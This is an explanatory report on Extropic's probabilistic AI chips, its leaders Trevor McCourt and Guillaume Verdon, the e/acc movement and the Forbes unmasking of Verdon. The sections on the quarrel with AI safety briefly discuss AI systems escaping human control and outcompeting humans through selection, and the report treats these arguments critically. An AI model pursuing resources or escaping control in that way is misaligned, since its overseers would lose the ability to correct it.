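# Trevor McCourt, Extropic and effective accelerationism

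## Who are Trevor McCourt and Guillaume Verdon, and what are Extropic and e/acc?

Extropic is an American start-up that designs computer chips for artificial intelligence. Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist, founded it in 2022 and is its chief executive. Trevor McCourt, an engineer who had worked with him at Google, is its chief technology officer. The company's chips draw random numbers from the heat in their own circuits, an approach called thermodynamic computing, and its engineers hope this will let AI run on far less electricity. In July 2026 Extropic (2026) announced a $75 million letter of intent with the US Department of Commerce.

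Verdon also helped start effective accelerationism, or e/acc, under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Members of this online movement want technological progress, especially in AI, to go as fast as possible. Few people knew that Verdon was Beff Jezos until Forbes identified him in December 2023. McCourt's public record is much smaller and mostly technical.

### Two careers in quantum computing

McCourt started out as a mechanical engineer. In First Principles' *Extropic* (2024), a podcast interview with him and Verdon, he said he was a student at the University of Waterloo in Ontario, with some manufacturing experience, when Verdon asked if he wanted to work on quantum machine learning. McCourt didn't know what that was but thought it sounded cool. The project became TensorFlow Quantum, Google's software library for machine learning on quantum computers. McCourt then spent a couple of years at Google's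 quantum hardware laboratory in Santa Barbara, designing and calibrating devices and studying how noise (unwanted random disturbance) affects them. He next went to MIT for a doctorate, where his research dealt with the role of noise in computational and living systems, according to Extropic (2023). He left without finishing, and Verdon said in the interview that it took a couple of months to persuade him to drop out.

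Verdon studied mathematics, physics and quantum information at McGill, Waterloo and the Perimeter Institute, according to BetaKit's *Founded by Alphabet alums, Canadian-led AI hardware startup Extropic*. He began what became TensorFlow Quantum during his doctorate, joined Google's quantum AI group, and later led quantum technology in the physics and AI team at X, Alphabet's laboratory for speculative projects.

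Both men gave up on quantum computing, for somewhat different reasons. Verdon thought quantum computers were decades away because correcting their errors takes so much extra hardware. McCourt doubted they would have many uses. He said on the podcast that most things people care about do not depend on long-range quantum effects and that ordinary computers already model them well, which made it hard for him to dedicate his life to the work.

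McCourt is almost certainly Extropic's chief technology officer. Deep Tech Week's page about the company, last indexed in May 2026, and OODA Loop's profile both list him in that role, with Verdon as chief executive. Deep Tech Week's speaker page, *Trevor McCourt*, has "CTO" in the heading but "co-founder and CEO" in the biography, and "CEO" is almost certainly a mistake. Whether McCourt counts as a founder is less clear. Extropic's 2023 statement names only Verdon as a founder, while Data Center Dynamics' *Ex-Alphabet researchers raise $14m for quantum startup Extropic* includes McCourt. Verdon's own account is consistent with either, since he says he had already turned down the big technology companies and moved back in with his parents when he began recruiting McCourt.

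### How a thermodynamic sampling unit works

Extropic calls its type of chip a thermodynamic sampling unit, or TSU. Sampling means producing random outcomes at the frequencies set by a probability distribution. A simple example is flipping a weighted coin that lands heads 70% of the time. Much of AI relies on sampling. A model that writes text, for example, calculates a probability for every possible next word and then picks one at random according to those probabilities.

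Ordinary chips sample in a roundabout way. Heat makes the atoms in any circuit jiggle, and engineers keep the jiggling from flipping a 1 to a 0 by switching bits at much higher energies, as Quanta Magazine's *Thermodynamic Computers Go With the (Energy) Flow* explains. This uses power and leaves the machine with no usable randomness of its own. To sample, the chip has to run a complicated but fully predictable circuit whose output merely looks random, then filter that output until the frequencies come out right. McCourt compared this to running an electric heater inside a freezer. The circuit is the heater, since a random stream of bits is disordered in much the way that heat is, and the filter is the freezer, which removes some of that disorder. Both use energy to reach a temperature in between.

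A TSU needs neither. Its basic element is the pbit, or probabilistic bit, a small circuit of ordinary transistors that runs at such low power that thermal noise keeps switching it between two values. A voltage sets the odds of each value. Each reading gives a fresh sample, provided the noise has had enough time to scramble the circuit since the last one. A single pbit is the weighted coin, a comparison that Extropic's *Thermodynamic Hardware* also makes. Pbits become useful when a great many are connected. Z1, the chip that Extropic introduced in *From One to One Billion* (2026), has 269,568 pbits, each linked to sixteen neighbours whose current values shift its odds.

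Suppose a pbit's two values are +1 and −1, and x is its bias plus the weighted sum of its neighbours' values. The equations in Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) imply that its chance of being +1 is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)), which is 50% at x = 0 and about 88% at x = 1. The chip redraws its pbits this way about 50 million times a second. Physicists call the arrangement an Ising model and first used it to describe magnets. Once it has settled, the frequency of each combination of values falls exponentially with its "energy", a number that depends on the weights. Programming a TSU means choosing weights that make the wanted combinations common.

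McCourt argues for sampling because the alternative, storing a table of probabilities, quickly becomes impossible. A table for one variable, divided into ten slices, has ten entries. A table for a hundred such variables has 10^100, more than any memory could hold. He acknowledged that not every distribution is that complicated, but a computer has to sample from those that are.

The first prototypes used superconducting aluminium and had to be kept extremely cold. The company has since moved to ordinary silicon and plans early access in 2027 to Z1, which it advertises as using up to 10,000 times less energy than graphics processors on suitable work. Outside physicists find the field promising but very young. Stephen Whitelam of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory told Quanta Magazine that designs so far can do about as much as the small neural networks of around 1990. David Wolpert of the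 Santa Fe Institute said in Communications of the ACM's *Thermodynamic Computing Becomes Cool* that reaching the field's full potential will likely take decades.

### What effective accelerationists believe

E/acc grew out of audio chats on Twitter at three in the morning. Verdon recalled in AlphaGrowth's *e/acc explained by @BasedBeffJezos* (2024) that he was working on secret projects at X and felt isolated, and around 2021 he started looking for like-minded people online. He found, among others, a pseudonymous user called Bayeslord. The regulars thought that people in technology had become pessimistic. They put much of the blame on effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good and has given much of its attention to the risk of catastrophe from AI. They also blamed the field of AI safety, whose researchers try to prevent serious harm from AI systems,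 including loss of human control over them. Verdon has also said that friends of friends in those circles became depressed about the future and that some took their own lives. The name e/acc was a joke at effective altruism's expense. "We decided to troll them a bit," Jezos said in a March 2023 discussion preserved in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023).

The main early statement of the doctrine is *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022) posted on 10 July 2022. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's idea of dissipative adaptation: when energy flows through matter, the matter tends to rearrange itself into forms that capture more of that energy and turn it into entropy (roughly, disorder). Things that copy themselves are good at this, so life spreads. Intelligence helps further, because a creature that recognises patterns finds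 more resources. Jezos and bayeslord treat companies and states as larger organisms containing many minds, and they regard capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it moves resources towards whichever of these organisms put them to use. They conclude that the universe favours larger and smarter civilisations that consume more energy, and that people should help the process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

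The physics supports less than they claim. The theorem they invoke, which goes back to Christopher Jarzynski and Gavin Crooks, compares the probability of a process with the probability of the same process in reverse. The ratio grows exponentially with the entropy produced. Their argument needs a way to rank two different futures, which the theorem does not provide.

Jezos and Bayeslord base their trust in markets on biology. In their version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, the average fitness of a population changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. If all the members are equally fit, selection can't change the average. They apply this to companies, technologies and laws, arguing that the whole system adapts faster when many variants compete. In their view, regulators reduce this variety, relying on simple models and incomplete information about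 a system too chaotic to steer. In 2023 Jezos gave the example of the pandemic, when China committed to one national policy while American states tried different ones and could compare the results.

He admitted in the same discussion that more variance means more potential for downside as well as upside, but he understated how much this matters. Selection improves a population by discarding the failures, which works when a failure is a bankrupt company but not when a single failure can destroy the whole population.

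### The quarrel with AI safety

The founders express a fear of central control throughout their writing about AI. Bayeslord traced some of his alarm to *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In the diyhpl.us transcript, he warns that he is paraphrasing heavily, then summarises the paper as a call for world government, predictive policing and a global panopticon.

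In the February 2024 conversation that AlphaGrowth transcribed, Verdon argued that if a government or a few institutions hold a near-monopoly on powerful AI, they can use it to steer what everyone else thinks, and people without an AI of their own will have no defence. He therefore opposes registration of AI processors and government back doors in hardware, and he wants developers to stay free to share their models openly. He regards safety advocates as an interest group that wants the law to require every company to have a safety department. He also thinks they demand an impossible proof that a complicated system has no chance of doing something terrible, and that halting development until someone provides it would mean halting permanently.

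*Tech Strikes Back*, in The New Atlantis, reports that both founders have repeatedly said they support alignment, the effort to make AI systems act in line with human interests, but object to letting fear guide the technology. Verdon thinks markets will do much of the aligning. He argues that people already live alongside corporations, which are more intelligent than any individual, and that economic exchange keeps them in line without a central authority.

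The strongest objection is to this point. A contributor to *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, thought the camps differed primarily over whether markets inherently align whatever competes in them. Corporations are weak evidence that they do. A corporation consists of people, sells to people and operates under laws that people can change, which limits how far its conduct can drift from what at least some humans want. AI systems that outperformed humans at everything would not need them as workers or, eventually, as customers. Competition among such systems would reward the ones that gained resources fastest, whether or not humans benefited. Jezos and Bayeslord partly accept that outcome. They write that e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life, and Jezos describes himself as a post-humanist who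 expects intelligence to move into machines to reach the stars.

Verdon responds by asking who would keep the central authority in check, and he says safety advocates never have a reply. He would rather have many people control many AI systems that balance one another than have a few systems under a body that might be mistaken or corrupt. This is a serious argument against concentrating power, but it concerns people who misuse AI they control. The safety worry is about AI that nobody controls, and spreading the systems around does not obviously fix that. The *Notes* also try to reassure anyone who fears a future of clever machines with no inner life, claiming that such "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones through evolution, but give no evidence for this.

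Other critics reject the starting point, arguing that a state is not good just because the universe tends towards it. A reader who commented beneath the *Notes* imagined a doctor who leaves a woman's cancer untreated because it is the will of the universe that her body should feed the nitrogen cycle. According to a contributor to *What are some good critiques of e/acc* on the Effective Altruism Forum, e/acc supporters tend to reply that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. That reply does not show that the outcome is good, and if the outcome were inevitable there would be little need for a movement to speed it up.

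### Which came first

Accounts differ on whether the movement or the company came first, partly because they count from different events. The better date for the movement's public start is May 2022, when, according to The New Atlantis, Jezos introduced effective accelerationism on Twitter. Studio Dirt dates the canonical texts from July, the month of the *Notes*, but the *Notes* refer readers to an earlier "original post by Swarthy", another pseudonymous writer. Verdon also remembers a first blog post on a newsletter account that he later lost.

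The founding of Extropic, which was earlier called Qyber, is harder to date. Extropic's *Thermodynamic PIONEERS* gives only the year 2022. In February 2024, Verdon said he wrote the second e/acc post, which contained more of the principles, around the time he was founding the company, when he was already thinking about thermodynamics. A month later he told the First Principles podcast that "a year and a half or whatnot" had passed since the founding, which points to roughly September 2022. So e/acc probably had a name and an audience a few months before Extropic existed, but the gap is small and the estimate rests on Verdon's loose recollections. The idea for the chip may be older than both. Verdon said it had been simmering for eight years, which would date it to about 2016, and that for a time it seemed so crazy that he thought he had lost his mind.

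## What did the Forbes unmasking reveal, and what did it change for Extropic?

On the evening of Friday 1 December 2023, Forbes published *Who Is @BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's E/Acc Movement?* Reporter Emily Baker-White, with contributions from her colleague Alex Konrad, identified Jezos as Guillaume Verdon and linked him to Extropic, which was then avoiding publicity. Verdon gave Forbes an interview in which, according to Studio Dirt, he called himself "just a gentle Canadian" and blamed the intensity of his persona on what social media algorithms amplify.

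According to BetaKit, The Information had already reported that summer that Extropic was working on a chip for large language models. But Verdon had kept his name, his company and his pseudonym separate until Forbes connected all three.

### How Forbes connected the names

Verdon described Forbes's investigation of him four weeks later in a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), though he was partly guessing at what had happened in the newsroom. By his account, one reporter came to him on a Thursday with incomplete information, and then Forbes staff compared notes and had "way too much". He said they had gone through filings with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, and had looked at his private Facebook account. He didn't specify which filings, but start-ups that raise money privately normally submit a notice to the SEC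 listing their executives, which would tie a person to a company.

The main evidence linking Verdon to Jezos was his voice. Verdon had given talks under his own name, and Jezos had spoken for hours in live audio discussions on Twitter. Verdon agreed when Fridman suggested that the reporters had compared the two sets of recordings. They would have needed a suspect before they could make that comparison, and the paper trail presumably gave them one.

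The reporters also contacted his investors, who messaged him that Forbes had figured out everything and asked what he was going to do. If he remembers their wording correctly, at least some of them already knew he was Jezos.

### Was it in the public interest?

Forbes justified naming Verdon on grounds of public interest. *Thot Police Forbes Has Doxed Beff* (2023), a furious defence of Verdon that Pirate Wires published the next day, used Baker-White's emails to report that she and her editors had agreed on this justification together. Verdon understood it to be based on the size of his audience, which had just reached 50,000 followers.

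A follower count is a weak reason by itself, and who was listening to Jezos is a better one. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had called him a "patron saint of techno-optimism", according to Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024), and Verdon told Fridman that executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of any move they made. He meant this as an argument for anonymity, but it is also good evidence of his influence.

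Verdon also had a commercial interest. As Jezos, he accused the leading AI companies of favouring regulation that would protect them from competitors. He was building an AI hardware company at the time and stood to gain if lawmakers rejected such regulation, but readers did not know this and could not take it into account. Verdon said he had wanted people to judge his ideas separately from his job and his past achievements. That wish is more reasonable for a physicist arguing about entropy than for an entrepreneur arguing about the rules for his own industry.

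Pirate Wires thought Verdon had far too little power to justify the exposure, since he ran an early-stage start-up and unofficially led a community that shared memes. Pirate Wires also said that the real targets were Andreessen and Garry Tan, the head of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, and that the Forbes article unfairly hinted that Jezos's posts had something in common with white supremacy. Its claim that Verdon was a minor figure contradicts his own defence, in which his opinion mattered enough to worry AI executives.

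Verdon said that pseudonyms let people challenge powerful institutions, and that anyone who wanted to silence him now knew where to apply pressure. He argued that if journalists unmask every anonymous writer who finds a large audience, only people who can withstand retaliation will be left to criticise the powerful. He also thought the pseudonym had changed how he reasoned, because watching what he said had gradually limited what he allowed himself to think.

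Fridman objected that one person could run many convincing bots behind anonymous accounts. Verdon suggested that platforms could certify an account as human without revealing whose it was. That would deal with bots, but it would not tell readers that the human sold AI hardware. Verdon could have disclosed that interest without giving his name, which would have made Forbes's case for publishing it much weaker. Because he hid it, publication was justified on balance, although it harmed anonymous speech.

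Part of the quarrel was over what "doxxing" means. Fridman had thought it meant revealing where somebody lives, while Verdon used it for exposing any private information against a person's wishes. Pirate Wires considered the argument over definitions a way of avoiding the moral question. Bayeslord, who had written the e/acc *Notes* with Verdon, kept his pseudonym, and Verdon hoped he would keep it forever.

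### The seed round

The New Atlantis reports that Verdon posted a photograph of himself under his real name the day after the article. On Monday 4 December, the next working day, Extropic announced that it had raised $14.1 million in seed funding, a start-up's first substantial round of investment.

Extropic announced its funding round after the article appeared, but it had almost certainly raised the money before then. Verdon already had investors for Forbes to call, and a round with eight named firms and fifteen named individuals takes longer than a weekend to assemble. The article probably affected only the timing of the announcement. Verdon told Fridman that he wanted to "get in front of it" because he had a responsibility to his company, and that this led him to disclose the business and some of its leadership.

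Kindred Ventures, an early investor in Uber and Coinbase, led the round. The individual investors included Tobias Lütke of Shopify, Aidan Gomez and Ivan Zhang of the AI company Cohere, Aravind Srinivas of Perplexity, Amjad Masad of Replit and the investor Naval Ravikant. Two others, Garry Tan and Chris Prucha, a co-founder of the software company Notion, appear in The New Atlantis among the technology figures who took an interest in e/acc. Mollman (2023), in *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space*, names Tan among those who added the e/acc label to their profiles.

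This is modest evidence that the movement helped the company raise money. Two of fifteen is not many, and both men may have invested for reasons unrelated to their interest in e/acc, since wealthy people in Silicon Valley often back the same start-ups.

The announcement also introduced McCourt to the public as chief technology officer, alongside Christopher Chamberland, the principal architect, who had led quantum computing design at Amazon Web Services and IBM. McCourt's role therefore became widely known partly because of a story about his colleague. The company's statement did not mention Jezos or e/acc. BetaKit put "Run by @BasedBeffJezos" directly beneath its headline, while SiliconANGLE's *Extropic raises $14.1M to build 'physics-based computing' hardware for generative AI* (2023) did not mention the pseudonym.

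Extropic disclosed very little about the chip, so SiliconANGLE relied on what AI processors usually contain, mainly circuits for multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) and plenty of fast memory, and on the earlier report about language models. It expected a rival to Nvidia's latest data-centre processor. Three months later, Extropic explained that it was in fact trying to avoid matrix multiplication.

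### Verdon under his own name

Verdon spent much of December giving interviews. On the 8th he joined Bayeslord and several others on the Upstream podcast episode *Beff Jezos on doxxing, e/acc, and why crypto will save AI* (2023). The episode opened with the unmasking and ran for more than eighty minutes, of which about five were on Extropic's hardware, according to the published timetable.

Verdon spoke at greater length in an episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast released on the 29th, shortly after Fridman interviewed Jeff Bezos. He defended billionaires as "kind of proof-of-stake voting", a comparison with cryptocurrencies in which people who hold more coins have more say in confirming transactions. According to Mollman, Verdon reasoned that founders such as Bezos and Elon Musk have shown they can allocate capital well and plan over decades, whereas politicians win elections by speaking well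 on television.

Fridman also asked him about four proposals from a paper by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers worried about AI. They wanted independent auditors to have access to AI laboratories, and a third of AI research funding to go to safety. They also wanted companies to take safety measures when they find dangerous capabilities in a model, and to be liable for harms they could have foreseen and prevented.

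Verdon had already said that whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does. He thought auditing firms would appear without government help because customers would want proof of reliability, and he called the one-third figure arbitrary. He did not address mandatory safety measures. He again raised his fear of concentrated power and called for a "separation of AI and state".

This position relies heavily on liability. A company that has to pay for the damage its AI causes will avoid unreliable systems, so the market should favour safe ones. This is sensible for harm that a company can pay for, but it fails for a catastrophe, because a company can lose only what it owns, however much damage it does. Fridman made a different objection, that markets contain manipulation and bad information. Verdon answered that this is why people need free speech and the free flow of information.

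Verdon drew his argument for distributing power from quantum computing. Engineers protect quantum information by spreading it across many quantum bits, so that damage to any one of them does not destroy it, and Verdon wanted control of AI spread in the same way. He cited OpenAI as an example of concentrated control, because a few board members had nearly brought down the organisation the month before. He saw the same weakness in hardware, where Nvidia dominated chip design, TSMC of Taiwan dominated manufacturing, and the Dutch company ASML dominated the machines that print the most advanced circuits. He said his own work was meant to widen the range of ways to build AI hardware, which made Extropic part of his political argument.

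The comparison is limited because quantum error correction handles scattered faults well but struggles with faults that hit many quantum bits at once. If different companies train AI systems by similar methods, those systems could share a flaw, and having many owners would not protect anyone from it.

Verdon declined to put a number on the chance that AI would kill most or all of humanity. He argued that civilisation is chaotic, so small uncertainties grow exponentially, and that frightened people imagine too many bad futures and too few good ones. This is a fair warning about precise estimates, but if chaos is a reason to dismiss the pessimists' predictions, it is also a reason to dismiss his own claim, earlier in the interview, that the laws of physics make a better future statistically likely.

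Before that question, Fridman had raised AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that natural selection will favour AIs over humans. Verdon replied that humans are doing the selecting, much as they did when they turned wolves into dogs, because they keep running the systems they find useful. His argument holds only as long as people decide which systems run.

### Did the article force Extropic into the open?

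Extropic revealed its technology in March 2024. It published a short technical "litepaper", *Ushering in the Thermodynamic Future*, and Verdon and McCourt appeared on the First Principles podcast on 12 March. On 15 March, Extropic (2024) issued a press release saying it had emerged from stealth that week. Trade press coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *AI startup Extropic emerges from stealth with superconducting processors*, described it the same way.

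The litepaper explained why the company was not building the processor that journalists had expected. According to the litepaper, today's AI programs spend around 25% of their time moving numbers in and out of memory. Even if a new chip did everything else instantly, a program would still take a quarter of its original time, so it would run at most four times as fast. Extropic chose to replace the whole procedure with physical sampling and to use different algorithms that depend on it.

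On the podcast Verdon said he "got doxxed in December", that the plan had always been to reveal more in March, and that the company was "right on schedule". First Principles published this three months after the unmasking, and a founder has reasons to present himself as in control. No earlier statement of the plan is available to check his account against. But it fits what the company did in December, when Extropic named its leaders and backers but did not disclose how its chip worked. At the end of that month Mollman was still calling it a stealth start-up.

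It also fits what he told Fridman about being cornered, because the two remarks are about different disclosures. The Forbes article very probably forced him to acknowledge the company and his pseudonym in December, but there is no good evidence that it brought forward the technical debut.

The publicity may have helped with hiring. The podcast ended with an appeal for recruits to fill four job openings, and listeners were told to apply through the advertisements because Verdon got so many direct messages on Twitter. But his fame as Jezos was also a problem for an engineering company. Verdon said most people assume that someone who has built a successful movement can't also succeed in technology, and he insisted that the chip was the mission he cared about most. He did not manage to separate the movement from the company in public. A year after the article, Reason was still introducing him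 as "Based Beff Jezos, co-founder of Extropic".

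## What has McCourt himself said about acceleration, energy and AI safety?

McCourt talks in public about noise, circuits and electricity. His longest interview is the March 2024 First Principles podcast with his colleague Verdon. He told Verdon that he was "definitely not as online as you" and called himself an engineer who got swept into Verdon's field.

The podcast's transcript has no speaker labels, but the speaker who calls for acceleration in one passage is almost certainly Verdon. He says that the company's superconducting neurons are more efficient than the brain, admits that this may scare some people, and argues that civilisation needs so much intelligence that "we just need to accelerate as fast as possible". The person who replies goes straight to which algorithms suit which devices, which is McCourt's usual subject. The episode's other remarks about acceleration come from someone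 who talks about leading a movement and getting too many messages on Twitter.

Verdon had described the goal as the "ultimate substrate for intelligence". A speaker who was probably McCourt then said that AI was in its birthing years and that there would never be an ultimate technology, only newer and better ones. The same speaker had apparently just argued that there was room for many kinds of chip.

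### Is noisy computing inevitable?

McCourt argued on the podcast that if engineers shrink any device far enough, the jostling of its atoms becomes too large to ignore. He thought this already explained much of the recent slowdown in efficiency gains, and he expected chip designers to need something like Extropic's methods within several generations of transistors. He therefore called the company "a little bit inevitable" and said it was trying to get there first. Later in the episode, he said he had been thinking his whole adult life about how noise helps and harms computing, which gave him a lot of confidence.

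The physics is sound, but on its own it doesn't show that chips like Extropic's are inevitable. Even if engineers can't avoid noise, they can correct the errors it causes instead of computing with it. McCourt himself published good evidence for this alternative in 2026.

### An assistant for everyone

By autumn 2025 he was talking mainly about electricity. *Climbing the AI Energy Wall* (2025), the University of Waterloo's announcement of his 8 October talk there, summarizes his argument that AI systems are becoming really useful but use far too much energy to serve everyone on the planet, so people will have to make computers much more efficient and produce far more energy.

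He estimated AI's energy needs in a 47-minute Extropic video, *Making AI Way More Energy Efficient* (2025). A viewer's written summary gives his formula as E = P × N × M × ε. P is the number of parameters in a model (the numbers it learns in training), N is the number of tokens (word fragments) it processes, M is a multiplier for reasoning, and ε is the energy used by one arithmetic operation, which he put at 0.7 picojoules on Nvidia's H100 processor. By this method, an advanced text assistant for everyone would use 20% of the current grid's power. Video or expert-level reasoning would use 10 to 100 times the grid's power and cost tens to hundreds of trillions of dollars to supply. He said of the expert-level chatbot, "I can't even count how many zeros are there."

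He probably meant the American grid. It has a little over 1 terawatt (a trillion watts) of generating capacity, so ten times the grid is roughly 10 terawatts. Power stations cost about a few dollars per watt, so tens of trillions of dollars would buy that much. The world's grids together deliver around 3.5 terawatts on average, and ten times as much would be hard to build for the same money.

Ten terawatts shared among 8 billion people is 1,250 watts each, enough to run a small electric heater continuously for every person on Earth. People currently use an average of about 440 watts of electricity each for all purposes. If McCourt meant the world's grids, the 1,250-watt figure rises to about 4,400 watts.

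The text assistant is easier to check. A fifth of 1 terawatt is 25 watts per person, enough for about 36 trillion operations a second at 0.7 picojoules each. A model with a trillion parameters needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so everyone could have 18 tokens a second around the clock, or 1.5 million a day. That is several times faster than people talk. Occasional chatbot use needs far less, but software agents that work all day and reason at length might need that much.

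The formula multiplies its terms together, so an error in any of them changes the answer in proportion. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters for each token. If that part is a tenth, the estimate falls from 20% of the grid to 2%. The hardware term is also uncertain, since Extropic used 0.177 picojoules for the same processor in 2026, about a quarter of McCourt's figure. Other corrections raise the total, because McCourt's 0.7 picojoules is what an H100 uses at its peak rate. Real language models reach only about 40% of that rate, and data centres also need energy for cooling.

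McCourt acknowledged in the video that models of a given ability are getting cheaper to run, but he thought the computing needs of the most advanced models were growing faster. He also thought hardware couldn't become much more efficient, because the energy of switching a logic gate "can't get that much smaller than it is today". His larger numbers therefore depend on what people will want. Efficiency gains could keep total energy use manageable if most people are content with last year's model, but ten times the American grid is plausible if everyone wants the best model working for them all day.

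### The 10,000-fold saving

Extropic presented its remedy at the end of October 2025 in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models* (Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues, 2025), which McCourt co-wrote. He and his colleagues proposed a computer built entirely from transistors that would generate images by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. They estimated that it could match a graphics processor (GPU) on a simple image benchmark using about one ten-thousandth of the energy.

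There is little reason to expect that saving across everything in McCourt's forecast, which would cut 10 terawatts to 1 gigawatt, the output of one large power station. According to The Quantum Insider's *Researchers Propose Thermodynamic Computing Architecture That Could Dramatically Reduce AI Energy Use*, the results rest on simulations and a tested random-number circuit, and it remains unclear whether the design scales to larger AI workloads. The energy use of the complete computer was estimated with a model. In the video, McCourt said the comparison was with a variational autoencoder, a kind of image generator, running on a GPU. Verdon had called this kind of generator "old school" on the podcast. Success on simple images is weak evidence of similar savings for the language assistants and video systems in McCourt's forecast.

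In *Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (2026), other researchers compared two working networks of pbits with a GPU on optimisation problems, calculating energy from each machine's power and running time. The smaller network, which they overclocked, cut energy use more than 50-fold, while the million-pbit network cut it only 3.6- to 5.1-fold. Both reductions are far smaller than the 10,000-fold claimed for Extropic's chip, but they can't refute that claim because the design and task were different.

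In *AI inference needs new hardware*, Normal Computing, a competitor, objects that pbit chips require customers to train new models, when they want to run the same models on a different machine.

### The 100-fold saving

Extropic partly answered that objection in September 2026 with Z1T, a family of models that resemble transformers, the design behind most current language models. Customers would still have to train new models, but of a more familiar kind. The company advertised energy savings of over 100-fold compared with GPUs. McCourt is not one of the Z1T paper's four authors.

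An ordinary transformer does not fit on the Z1 chip because each pbit has only sixteen connections. Z1T therefore uses layers in which each output depends on four inputs, instead of the 512 in an ordinary layer of the same width. Each input takes up four pbits, so four inputs use all sixteen connections. The chip samples its pbits repeatedly and averages the results to approximate the exact numbers a normal network would calculate. A conventional programmable chip beside it handles the operations that Z1 can't do.

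Extropic's engineers modelled the energy use of Z1, though they had experimental data on similar pbits from an earlier chip and timed a real H100. They estimated that a small four-layer model would use 0.29 microjoules per token on their system and 40.9 on an H100, a ratio of 139. That assumes the H100 runs at only 10% of its peak rate. The ratio would be about 35 at the 40% that Extropic cites for Meta's Llama 3, and 14 at the full rate.

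The engineers justify the low rate partly by noting that GPUs handle sparse models badly. But they calculated the H100's energy as if it ran the model densely, including every multiplication by zero, so sparsity should not slow it down. A better reason for the low rate is that the model is tiny and handles one request at a time. As Extropic acknowledges, an H100 is substantially more efficient when it processes many requests together, which is how large services normally use it.

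The estimate also leaves out the final step, in which the model scores every token in its vocabulary. Including it raises Extropic's total from 0.29 to about 136 microjoules per token, more than three times what the H100 uses for everything before that step. The H100 also has to do the final step, so this doesn't show that it uses less energy overall. Extropic suggests running that step on a GPU or another accelerator. But if the step takes as much energy on a GPU as all the GPU's earlier work, the 139-fold saving falls to about twofold, because both systems would use that energy. The saving should shrink less in larger models, where the final step is a smaller share of the work.

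The engineers also excluded the energy of moving data between the two chips, and they did not work out how many Z1 chips the model would need. They compared the energy use of models with the same dimensions but did not match them for quality. Extropic found in its own experiments that dense models learn more than sparse ones from the same amount of computation. MindStudio, an AI software company, estimates that a sparse model needs roughly ten times more computation than a dense one to reach the quality of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. A GPU could probably get equal results from a smaller dense model and use less energy than it does in the comparison.

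Extropic replies that a sparse operation on Z1 uses so little energy that the extra computation is acceptable. It also expects later chips to save much more energy, because the conventional helper chip uses 97% of the estimated total. Moving the helper chip's work onto pbits might bring the saving to 1,000-fold. This is a reasonable direction for research, but that chip does not exist yet. With the 14-fold saving at the H100's full rate, McCourt's 10 terawatts would still be about 700 gigawatts.

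### A different remedy from MIT

McCourt may have left Extropic. The directory page that lists him as chief technology officer was last indexed in May 2026, and two papers he led that autumn give MIT as his only affiliation. Both papers are about AI chips and list no competing interests, which would be odd if he were still an executive at an AI chip company. His name is also missing from *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs*, an August 2026 paper by Verdon and others at the company. There seems to have been no public announcement of a departure.

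McCourt was still working on AI's energy use in October, when McCourt, Fiete and Chuang (2026), in *Fault-tolerant foundation models*, called energy a main bottleneck on AI deployment and asked whether language models could run on cheap, unreliable hardware. They trained thousands of models on simulated chips that randomly dropped blocks of four weights. Models trained without faults broke down when faults appeared. Models trained with faults coped well and, beyond a certain size, kept more of their capacity as they grew. The largest had about a billion parameters. Testing the trend at commercial scale would take about 100 million GPU hours, which the researchers say no university can afford.

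A month later, in *Reliable arithmetic circuits using less reliable (sub-digital) logic* (2026), McCourt, Fiete and colleagues proposed lowering the voltage of ordinary digital chips. The energy needed to switch a logic gate rises with the square of the voltage. Processors run at about 1 volt, while the thermal limit is nearer 25 millivolts. Engineers have stayed well above that limit because they assumed that one failed gate would ruin a circuit, and small manufacturing differences between transistors make many gates fail at low voltage.

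McCourt and his colleagues found in simulations that a bad gate at low voltage weakens its signal only slightly, and a working gate further along restores it. The circuit gives a wrong answer only when a cluster of neighbouring gates fails. They give the circuit's chance of failing as P_f ≈ cN(P_g)^k, where N is the number of gates, P_g is the chance that any one gate fails, c is about ½, and k is the cluster size. The cluster size grows as the voltage falls, reaching about 8 at roughly 80 millivolts. At that voltage, if each gate has a 1% chance of failing, a circuit of 10,000 gates has about one chance in two trillion of failing.

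McCourt and colleagues project that such chips could run AI on 10 to 100 times less energy. They have not built one, and they say that current leaking through idle transistors and errors caused by timing and heat remain problems. Still, the plan is a big change from the 2025 video, in which McCourt said switching energy could not fall much further and offered sampling chips as the solution. He and his colleagues now call their plan arguably much more tractable than "reinventing deep learning". They do not name a company, but Extropic's plan to develop new kinds of model for new hardware fits that description. McCourt has not disowned the older idea, since he and his colleagues still listed probabilistic processors in October among the designs that could save a great deal of energy.

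McCourt's concern about energy is more credible because he changed the remedy he proposed and kept making the argument in papers that would not help sell Extropic's chips.

### His silence on AI safety

McCourt says nothing about AI risk, regulation or e/acc in the First Principles interview, the summary of the Extropic video, the Waterloo announcement or the main text of his two autumn papers. The podcast host did not ask him about any of them. He may have expressed opinions on these subjects in his posts on X.

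McCourt comes closest to discussing AI safety in the opening of the November paper. He and his colleagues note that the most advanced models can defeat leading security systems and win gold at mathematics olympiads, but they object only that such models use too much energy for most people to have them. Engineers seldom discuss policy in a paper on circuits, so this emphasis may reveal little about his view of the risks.

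His research on faults deals with chips that make arithmetic mistakes. This is not AI safety work in the usual sense either, because a model could run perfectly on such a chip and still do harm. He has no stated position on open-source AI. He and his MIT colleagues released their code and several terabytes of trained models, but academics often do this and the models are small, so the release is poor evidence of what he thinks companies should do with powerful models.

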